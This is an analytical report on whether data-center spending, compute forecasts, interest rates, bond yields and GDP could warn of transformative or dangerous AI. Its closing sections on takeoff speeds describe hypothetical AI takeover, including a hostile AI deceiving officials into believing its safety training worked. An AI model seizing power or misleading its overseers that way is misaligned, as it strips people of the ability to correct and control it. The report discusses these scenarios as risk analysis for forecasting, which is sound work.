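Newer figures change this only a little. Productivity growth has risen since Nordhaus wrote, but in a single step, whereas a singularity would need it to keep rising. Demand from data centers has made some investment goods, such as memory chips, more expensive, which points away from a singularity. The two tests that pointed toward a singularity still do, and they correspond to the two strong readings in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker.

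The tests are much better at describing the past economy than at ruling out a sudden change. Nordhaus's answer depends on how easily capital can replace labor, and economists estimate this from decades in which machines could not do most jobs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, notes that many economic models predict explosive growth if AI makes that replacement possible.

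Growth might even take off without meeting Nordhaus's main condition. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which more capital generates more data, the data make AI more productive, and this pays for more capital. This loop produces runaway growth even if capital is initially a poor substitute for labor, although neither data nor capital could do so alone. Estimates of how well machines replaced workers in the past would therefore give little warning of such growth.

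## Does data-center spending give early warning of larger training runs?

Data-center spending gives good early warning of how much computing power AI companies will have, but not of how much they will use to train any one model. The spending comes before a new model's effects on revenue or productivity, because companies have to pay for chips before they can train the model on them. A training run is the long computation that creates a model, and developers have made models more capable partly by making these runs larger.

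### How much companies are spending

Capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. Not all of this spending buys computing, since some goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

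Forecasts a few months ahead have been accurate. Stewart reports that in February 2026 Epoch AI projected first-quarter spending by the largest cloud companies at $155.1 billion, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion. The four companies' own forecasts for the year were less accurate. In January they totaled about $640 billion, and the October total was roughly 14% higher.

Analysts disagree much more about 2027 and 2028. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文馨, 2026) collects most of the forecasts below, and TrendForce's forecast comes from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

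| Forecaster | What it covers | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | All AI-related spending | $1.4 trillion, nearly double | Quarterly growth slows sharply, perhaps to zero |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | Over $1.5 trillion, up 60% | – |
| Goldman Sachs | Largest cloud companies | $1.2 trillion, up 50% | – |
| Entext | Largest cloud companies | Up about 25% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | – | Up 12% |
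| Capital Economics | AI investment | – | Down about 10% |

The dollar totals cover different groups of companies, so the growth rates are easier to compare. Applied to 2026 spending of $730 billion, Entext's rate gives about $910 billion in 2027 and JPMorgan's gives about $1.4 trillion. The forecasters disagree on whether spending will rise in 2028.

Long-range estimates also change quickly. 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026) reports that expected capital spending by five large cloud companies from 2026 to 2030 rose from $5.3 trillion in August to $5.8 trillion in early December. This spending is now expected to exceed the cash their businesses bring in over the next few years.

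### Contracts signed years ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, and their contracts can run for many years. Anthropic's third-quarter filing listed $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for computing. The payment dates below come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

| Period | Payments due |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
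| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion |

An update on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion and the first year's payments to $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

The first year's payments are the most useful as a signal. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. If it pays about $70 billion over the next 12 months, its spending will be roughly 75% above that rate, even without new contracts. Only 6% of the first year's payments fall under contracts that someone can still terminate or that depend on unmet conditions, such as a supplier raising money to build, compared with about 25% of later payments.

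The full $895.4 billion is a weaker signal. Nolan reports that Anthropic intends to replace its short contracts with cheaper long ones, which would raise its commitments even if it used the same number of chips. Amodei has also said the company plans for low growth, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so it can still pay if demand falls short. The commitments may therefore understate the computing Anthropic hopes to use.

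Adding these commitments to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would also count some spending twice. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110 billion and owes Google at least $121.3 billion, and both companies will use some of that money to pay for data centers that their own totals already include.

### From announcement to trained model

The times below are approximate, and the stages often overlap.

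| Stage | What outsiders can see | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement and contracts | Press releases, company filings, bond sales | Several months |
| Permits and power | Air-quality permits, requests to grid operators | Varies by place |
| Construction | Satellite images | Under two years from empty land to operation |
| Chip installation | Chip sales | About three months, sometimes weeks |
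| Final training run and testing | Very little | Several months |
| Release | The model itself | – |

Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing in November 2025, before its revenue surged. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders agreed to provide in early 2026. Lenders supplied about $15.2 billion for five data centers before construction began. Another $34.5 billion was for chips, and lenders release that money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion of it by summer 2027, which would leave nearly a third of the chip money unspent more than a year and a half after the announcement.

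Construction can give up to two years' warning, but reported capital expenditure gives much less. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and companies install them last. For example, a company might buy chips in mid-August 2026 and report the spending at the end of October. If installation, training and testing each take three months, the chips start work in mid-November, training ends in mid-February, and the model is released in mid-May. The spending figure would then come out only three and a half months before training ends, and six and a half months before the release.

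The share of announced projects that are delayed or cancelled is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's database includes a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion, so it omits projects that never got past an announcement. Known setbacks vary in size. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, or about 3%, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In January 2025 it also paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, but Epoch AI now expects that site to be the largest it tracks when it is finished in 2028. The Chinese company Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers.

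### How satellite images test announcements

A large AI data center is hard to hide because it needs so much cooling. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. It then estimates the site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans. At Google's site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

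Permits help where the images are unclear. Backup generators pollute the air, so companies usually need a permit that lists them. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates that ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building and settled on 147.

The method can still go wrong. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Fairwater because it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. It now thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its database probably covers about 46% of the world's AI computing, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Images also can't show who is using the chips, and rental agreements for a particular site are often secret.

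Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates of the power available for computing equipment, in megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

| Site | November 2026 | When complete |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 (2028) |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 | 1,531 (2027) |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | – |
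| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 (2028) |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | – | 1,750 (2028) |
| Meta Hyperion | – | 1,632 (2028) |

Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity, because its chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven months.

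### Turning dollars into training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to create a model. Researchers often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. One H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that most of the largest training runs use. The conversion from dollars is:

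training compute = spending × H100-equivalents per dollar × operations per second × utilization × length of run in seconds × share of chips given to the run

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilization for the main part of training.

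At $38 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion buys about 2.6 gigawatts of data-center capacity. Based on Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle and Colossus 2, a gigawatt supports roughly 0.75 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so $100 billion would buy roughly 2 to 3.1 million. The run lengths in the table are assumptions.

| Step, for $100 billion | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
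| H100-equivalents | 2 million | 2.6 million | 3.1 million | 1.6 |
| Utilization | 15% | 25% | 35% | 2.3 |
| Length of run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days | 2 |
| Share of chips given to the run | 1% | 4% | 30% | 30 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁷ | about 200 |

The last step alone could change the answer by a factor of 30, compared with about seven for the first three steps together.

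That share is so uncertain because most computing goes to other things. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about 10% on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs made up 12% and 23% of this spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations performed than of the money spent.

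The high and middle values in the table come from this kind of evidence. Suppose a developer uses three quarters of its computing for research and development, as Anthropic roughly did in early 2026, and 10% of that for one final run. The run uses 7.5% of the developer's computing for the year. If it lasts 90 days, it occupies about 30% of the developer's chips during that time. But capital expenditure figures cover the whole industry. If the developer has 12% of the world's AI computing, the same run occupies less than 4% of the world's AI chips. If the developer splits the training budget equally among four models, each run occupies about 1%.

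The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Denain and Wu's utilization rate and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, a run that size would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. It could cost more if much of it was reinforcement learning, where models learn from trial and error and utilization is lower. Even $2.8 billion is less than 0.4% of what the four big companies expect to spend in 2026, so a developer could make its next run ten times larger without visibly changing the industry's total spending.

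The capacity for much larger training runs probably exists already. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. At 25% utilization, that many chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, eight times as much as Grok 4's training run. But large sites usually run many jobs at once, and outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has devoted a whole site to a single training run.

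### Chip sales and the demand from customers

Chip sales are a better guide to computing power than spending is because they are less affected by construction costs and price changes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its newest generation, Rubin, so the data could also reflect a pause between products. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled.

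The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its general computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, and both have improved more in newer chips than raw speed has. New hardware can therefore greatly increase the number of agents running without allowing a similar increase in training.

Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training. Stewart cites estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year in mid-2026, while supply was growing three- to fourfold. A developer with more customers than it can serve might use new capacity to serve them rather than to train a bigger model.

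### Did past increases in spending come first?

Epoch AI describes data-center construction as a source of "early, concrete signals" about the capacity to develop AI. The evidence supports this claim about capacity better than the claim that spending predicts larger training runs or more capable models.

Companies sometimes buy AI chips because existing models have impressed them, as happened in 2023. The computing power of AI chips sold grew about sixfold that year, and Epoch AI notes that this surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

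Grok 4 is a clearer example of spending coming first. xAI's Colossus 1 site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and twice as many by February 2025. The company trained Grok 4 there and released it in July 2025, ten months after the site opened and five months after its capacity doubled. The site's growth was good reason to expect a large training run, but it didn't show how capable the model would be.

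Changes in total spending are harder to connect to the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, several years before the investment boom began. If total spending determined that rate, growth should have sped up during the boom. But developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025, so a recent change could have gone unnoticed.

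One explanation is that leading developers can get more computing power by taking a larger share of what exists. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had a little over a million at the end of 2025, so the deal could increase its computing power by more than a quarter without any new construction.

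OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their share of the world's computing indefinitely. If they have 20% between them and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Morgan Stanley forecasts that it will grow by only 12% in 2028. Spending may therefore become a much better guide to the largest runs by about 2030, and the first change it indicates could be a slowdown.

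### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Spending also becomes a worse guide to capability as each dollar buys more. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Better algorithms matter more, tripling models' efficiency each year according to an estimate cited by Carollo and colleagues. At that rate, a developer can get the same performance a year later with a third of the computing.

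The table combines the two rates with different changes in yearly spending. "Effective computing" counts an algorithm that halves the computing needed the same as doubling the number of chips.

| Change in spending | Computing bought, compared with the year before | Effective computing bought |
|---|---|---|
| Down 10% | 1.2 times | 3.5 times |
| No change | 1.3 times | 3.9 times |
| Up 12% | 1.5 times | 4.4 times |
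| Up 77%, as in 2026 | 2.3 times | 6.9 times |

Even if spending fell by 10%, new purchases would provide 3.5 times as much effective computing power as those of the year before. Flat spending is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is about to slow. But developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so algorithmic progress might slow if their computing power stopped growing.

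Prices can also rise for a while. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply, so a developer's spending could rise by that much with no increase in computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory, which has become more expensive, now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

Over several years, though, falling costs are likely to matter more, and a safety trigger set in dollars would soon be out of date. If the long-run rates continue, a model that needs $10 billion of chips today will need about $2.6 billion in a year and less than $700 million in two.

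## Do financial markets warn earlier than revenue or GDP?

Market prices could give an earlier warning than revenue or GDP because they depend on what investors expect. An investor who becomes convinced that AI will transform the economy in five years can trade on that belief the same day, whereas revenue and GDP change only after customers have bought and used the AI. Prices are also public within seconds, and nobody revises them. So far, though, they have been hard to interpret. Real interest rates have risen, but probably mostly for reasons other than AI, and releases of better models have tended to push bond yields down.

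### Why extinction and explosive growth should both raise interest rates

The best-known argument concerns the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns above inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that this rate should rise if investors expect AI to make everyone much richer soon or to kill everyone. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, which leaves less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more interest.

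Economists summarize the logic in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption. The term ρ (rho) is how much people discount the future because they are impatient or may not live to see it, and σ (sigma) is how strongly they want to even out their consumption over time.

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. If growth were 30%, a common definition of explosive growth, the rate would be 31%.

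Extinction works through ρ. Suppose growth stays at 2% but humanity has a 5% chance of dying out each year. A lender who would otherwise accept 3% now has only a 95% chance of being alive to spend the repayment, so:

1 + r = 1.03 ÷ 0.95

This gives a rate of about 8.4%.

In practice, investors are uncertain about both outcomes. The table shows how far the ten-year real rate would rise, with the same values of ρ and σ, if investors gave each outcome the probability shown and otherwise expected steady growth of 2%.

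| Chance within ten years | Growth jumps to 30% after year five | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| 25% | +2.0 points | +3.0 points |
| 50% | +4.6 points | +7.4 points |

A one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade would justify drastic action, but it would move the ten-year interest rate by only about one percentage point. Rates often move that much for ordinary reasons.

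### What past interest rates show

In an earlier post on the same argument, Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They did no formal statistical test, and the evidence is weaker than it looks because the ten-year periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together. None of these countries has had explosive growth, so the data cannot show how rates would behave before it.

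Evidence on how people respond to extinction risk is even scarcer, so the studies used here are about individual risks of death. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that this behavior affects national interest rates.

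Chow and colleagues also modeled the US 30-year real interest rate. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within ten years raised the rate by 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years raised it by 13. The actual rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that investors either had good reason to think transformative AI was far off or were making an enormous mistake.

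### How bond yields respond to new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields on US government bonds, the returns that buyers earn, changed around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell around these dates by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later.

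To check whether this was luck, they drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured the change in yields around them. With a window of 15 trading days on either side, chance would produce a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds. With 30 days on either side, it would do so 13% of the time, which is weak evidence.

They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a site where people forecast when general AI will arrive. The median forecast date moved closer after 17 releases and further away after 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that forecasters treated as signs of faster progress. For the shorter window, the chance of so extreme a result around those releases was below 1%. Dropping any single release made little difference.

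The fall in yields contradicts the simplest form of the interest-rate argument, which predicts that faster AI progress will raise them. Under a standard model, the fall implies that the average release reduced investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic during an AI boom, so either the estimate is too large or something else lowered yields.

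One possible explanation is inequality. If the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, they will buy more safe bonds and push yields down. The results in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up by the economist Björkegren, fit this explanation fairly well. Yields fell around releases of models that companies kept on their own servers but rose around releases of open-weight models, whose benefits anyone can share. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest instead that faster growth would make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return on it.

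Bad news about AI can lower yields too. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, notes that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points on October 15, 2026, despite two worse-than-expected inflation reports. If both good and bad news can push yields down, a small move in either direction is weak evidence about how close dangerous AI is.

### Can anyone profit by betting on extinction?

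A trader who expects AI to raise interest rates can sell borrowed bonds and buy them back when their price falls. But the trade pays only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the profit. If extinction comes suddenly, the trader gains nothing, so they have little reason to make the trade that would move prices beforehand.

Chow and colleagues reply that borrowing makes sense even if the market never corrects. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year should be willing to borrow $10 today and repay up to $20 if they survive, since the average repayment is then only $10. But few people can borrow large sums for decades at close to the government's rate, and the market they would have to move was worth about $17 trillion in 2023. The objection is much weaker for explosive growth, because a trader who correctly predicts growth will be alive to spend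 the profit. Bond prices are therefore better suited to warning of an AI boom than of an AI catastrophe.

Investors may also not be thinking about the question. One commenter on the post doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind, and another pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make multi-year interest-rate bets. Chow and colleagues estimated that people who bet on a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would make about $1 trillion if it happened, which gives investors a strong incentive to consider the question. That incentive is probably more effective over five or ten years than over thirty, since few funds can wait decades to be proved right.

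Covid-19 is the commenters' main example of markets reacting slowly. US shares began to crash on February 20, 2020, although some forum members had been preparing for a pandemic since late January. Other commenters replied that the crash began just as the virus was visibly spreading in several countries, and that most of those who worried early had still expected governments to contain it. Either way, investors gave at most a few weeks' warning of a familiar kind of disaster.

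Economists also disagree about how people would behave if they expected an AI boom. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". People who expect more of today's goods may save less, but people who expect new ones, such as a treatment for ageing, might save more to afford them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a race to be wealthy before transformative AI arrives and predicts one-year interest rates of 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

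Finally, central banks and government borrowing move interest rates all the time. Chow and colleagues answer that growth of 30% a year would outweigh everything else, which is true when investors are nearly sure it is coming. But their model gives a rise of only half a percentage point for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and an ordinary budget deficit could easily hide a rise that small.

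### Share prices and company valuations

Share prices don't show the risk of extinction separately from everything else that affects a company's value. Shares are worth nothing if everyone dies, so a 10% chance of extinction should lower their price by about 10%, and one good earnings report could offset that.

A high valuation is also consistent with very different futures. In this invented example, two companies are worth nothing if they fail, and the calculation does not discount profits for arriving later.

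| What investors are betting on | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very profitable software company | 50% | $4 trillion | $2 trillion |
| A company whose AI can do most human work | 2% | $100 trillion | $2 trillion |

Someone who sees only the $2 trillion price can't tell which bet investors are making. The first needs no dangerous AI at all.

Valuations from spring 2025 suggest that investors were mostly making the first kind of bet. OpenAI was valued more highly than Anthropic, and this lead owed much to its brand. The valuation of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that promised to sell nothing until it had built superintelligent AI, is clearer evidence. *Finance and AI Timelines* put it at $32 billion, about an eighth of OpenAI's. If success would make the start-up worth $100 trillion, that valuation implies about a 0.03% chance of success.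 The post also argued that investors who paid Nvidia's high share price were betting against superintelligence, because a superintelligent AI could design chips without Nvidia's engineers. This is less convincing, because Nvidia could earn a fortune before then.

Explosive growth could lower share prices by raising interest rates. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $74 today at a real interest rate of 3% but only $35 at 11%, so expected profits would have to more than double to keep the share price level. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to new models in either Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

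Valuations are more useful as a guide to how much money developers can raise. A developer with a high valuation can raise billions by selling a small stake, so a rising valuation may come before more spending on data centers. But a fall, such as the one in Chinese AI shares in autumn 2026, can reflect lower profit expectations even while the models keep improving.

### What real yields implied in December 2026

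The US ten-year real yield was 2.95% on December 3, 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. The 30-year real yield was about 2.95% on September 24 (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). It had reached 3.05% in July, its highest since the Treasury resumed selling these bonds in 2010 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026, *3% Real TIPS Yields*), but that was below its 1998–2001 peak of 4.40%.

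If AI had caused the entire rise in the ten-year yield since 2022, and investors had ignored AI before then, the method behind the first table would imply either about a 17% chance of explosive growth in the second half of the next ten years or about a 12% chance of extinction within those ten years.

AI probably caused only a small part of the 2026 rise in Treasury yields. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) lists a US budget deficit of about 6% of GDP and expected increases in central-bank rates among the causes. Big technology companies also competed with the government for savings, issuing almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. In three models described in *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026), expected short-term rates account for much of the increase.

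*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) cites strategists at the bank ING, who attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI. They attributed about 70% of that fifth to hopes for productivity and 25% to AI companies' borrowing. If AI caused a fifth of the whole increase since 2022, the implied chances fall to about 4% for explosive growth and 3% for extinction.

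The rise in real yields also did not come especially early. The Treasury sold new ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.50% on July 30, so about a third of the rise since 2022 came after that date, but Anthropic's revenue surge had been clear since April. Bond investors may still be ahead of the productivity statistics, if the gains they hope for arrive.

A trigger set at a three-percentage-point rise in the ten-year real yield would avoid most false alarms caused by deficits and central banks. But if fear of extinction were the only cause, yields would not rise that far until investors saw about a one-in-four chance of extinction within a decade.

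## Could AI become dangerous before the economy shows it?

Many people who study AI risk have expected AI to transform the economy before it could do irreversible harm. If they are right, ordinary growth figures are reassuring. But in 2026 AI seems to have sped up research inside at least one company while US productivity growth stayed near its recent average. Revenue surged, so it may still give some warning, though how much depends on how quickly faster research leads to dangerous AI.

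### Defining a takeoff by economic growth

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In a 2018 definition quoted by AI Impacts, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so a slow takeoff would give everyone years of very fast growth as a warning.

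Christiano reasoned that people usually build a worse version of a technology first, and that a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if everyone used it wherever that was profitable. Her definition doesn't require people to actually use the software, so AI could meet it while measured growth stayed the same. But some people reason from actual growth. They argue, for example, that transformative AI must be more than five years away because otherwise it would already be adding to GDP.

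That inference can fail even when AI progresses smoothly, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues. Suppose AI supplies 1% of world output and triples every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year. Total growth would be 4% in the first year, 8% in the second, 18% in the third and 42% in the fourth. Countries sometimes achieve 8% growth without AI, yet here it would come only two years before 42%.

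### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for planning is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come when an AI seizes power, or earlier, when a company deploys or finishes training a system that nobody will manage to stop. He expects people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

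Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI's abilities, but not necessarily of the same abilities, and each effect takes its own time to appear:

warning from GDP = (date of dangerous abilities + time until the point of no return) − (date of economically useful abilities + time until growth rises)

AI could become dangerous before or after the economy shows its effects. Anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match. Kokotajlo also argues that if all the important abilities arrive together, AI will go from being of little use to being able to do everything too quickly for the change to show up in GDP first. If they arrive separately, he argues, the dangerous ones may come first.

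He gives several reasons why harm could take less time than growth. To speed up the world economy, companies must design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Political and military power can change hands faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A hostile AI might only need to persuade officials that the safety method used to train it had worked and that the critics were paranoid. People could also use a less independent AI to win the same argument. Or persuasive AI could damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on safety measures.

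Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't speed up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and Christiano objected to it. World output is also a very broad measure. Figures for European shipping might have shown much more, just as AI revenue can show changes that don't show up in GDP.

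Kokotajlo then describes two futures in which growth gives the wrong idea of how much warning people get:

| | Profitable AI, slow factories | Secret government project |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Weaker AI earns a lot and alarms everyone, but new products take years to affect GDP | A government takes over the big computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought |
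| Point of no return | Before growth speeds up | Before growth speeds up |
| Growth afterwards | Jumps from 3% to 300% a year | Output doubles in four years, then in one |
| Christiano's definition | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
| Chance to prepare | Good | Poor |

In the first future, GDP gives no warning but AI revenue gives plenty. His argument is therefore much weaker against revenue than against GDP.

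In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo wrote that Christiano still expected economic growth to speed up first. Christiano reasoned that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they would have months or years to deploy one model before a substantially better one arrived. He was right about software, where Anthropic's revenue surged within months of a better model, but there has been no similar surge in GDP.

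Christiano's own timeline is now much shorter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Christiano thought AI could take over within 6–12 months and called for a pause. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, so a takeover on that schedule would come before the growth that was expected to precede it.

In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He chose this measure over GDP because AI's abilities might grow explosively with little or delayed effect on GDP. His median estimate was three years for the whole economy and five for software and hardware research, with a 10% chance that takeoff for the whole economy would take less than about four months. This measure tracks danger more closely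 than GDP does, but nobody publishes it, and Davidson acknowledged that it would be hard to observe.

### AI research inside a company

A developer with enough chips and electricity can use AI to speed up its own research without selling anything. Its staff give research work to a new model, which helps them build the next model sooner. That model can do more of the work, and the cycle repeats.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. Researchers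 probably hand over the tasks they expect agents to complete, so these rates may not apply to the rest of their work.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, and none of it counts as revenue. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used as much as $23,000 a day.

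OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, says that people remain central to the company's research because staff still set priorities and judge results. It adds that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as these measures. OpenAI's chief scientist was nevertheless worried, and at the same time called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

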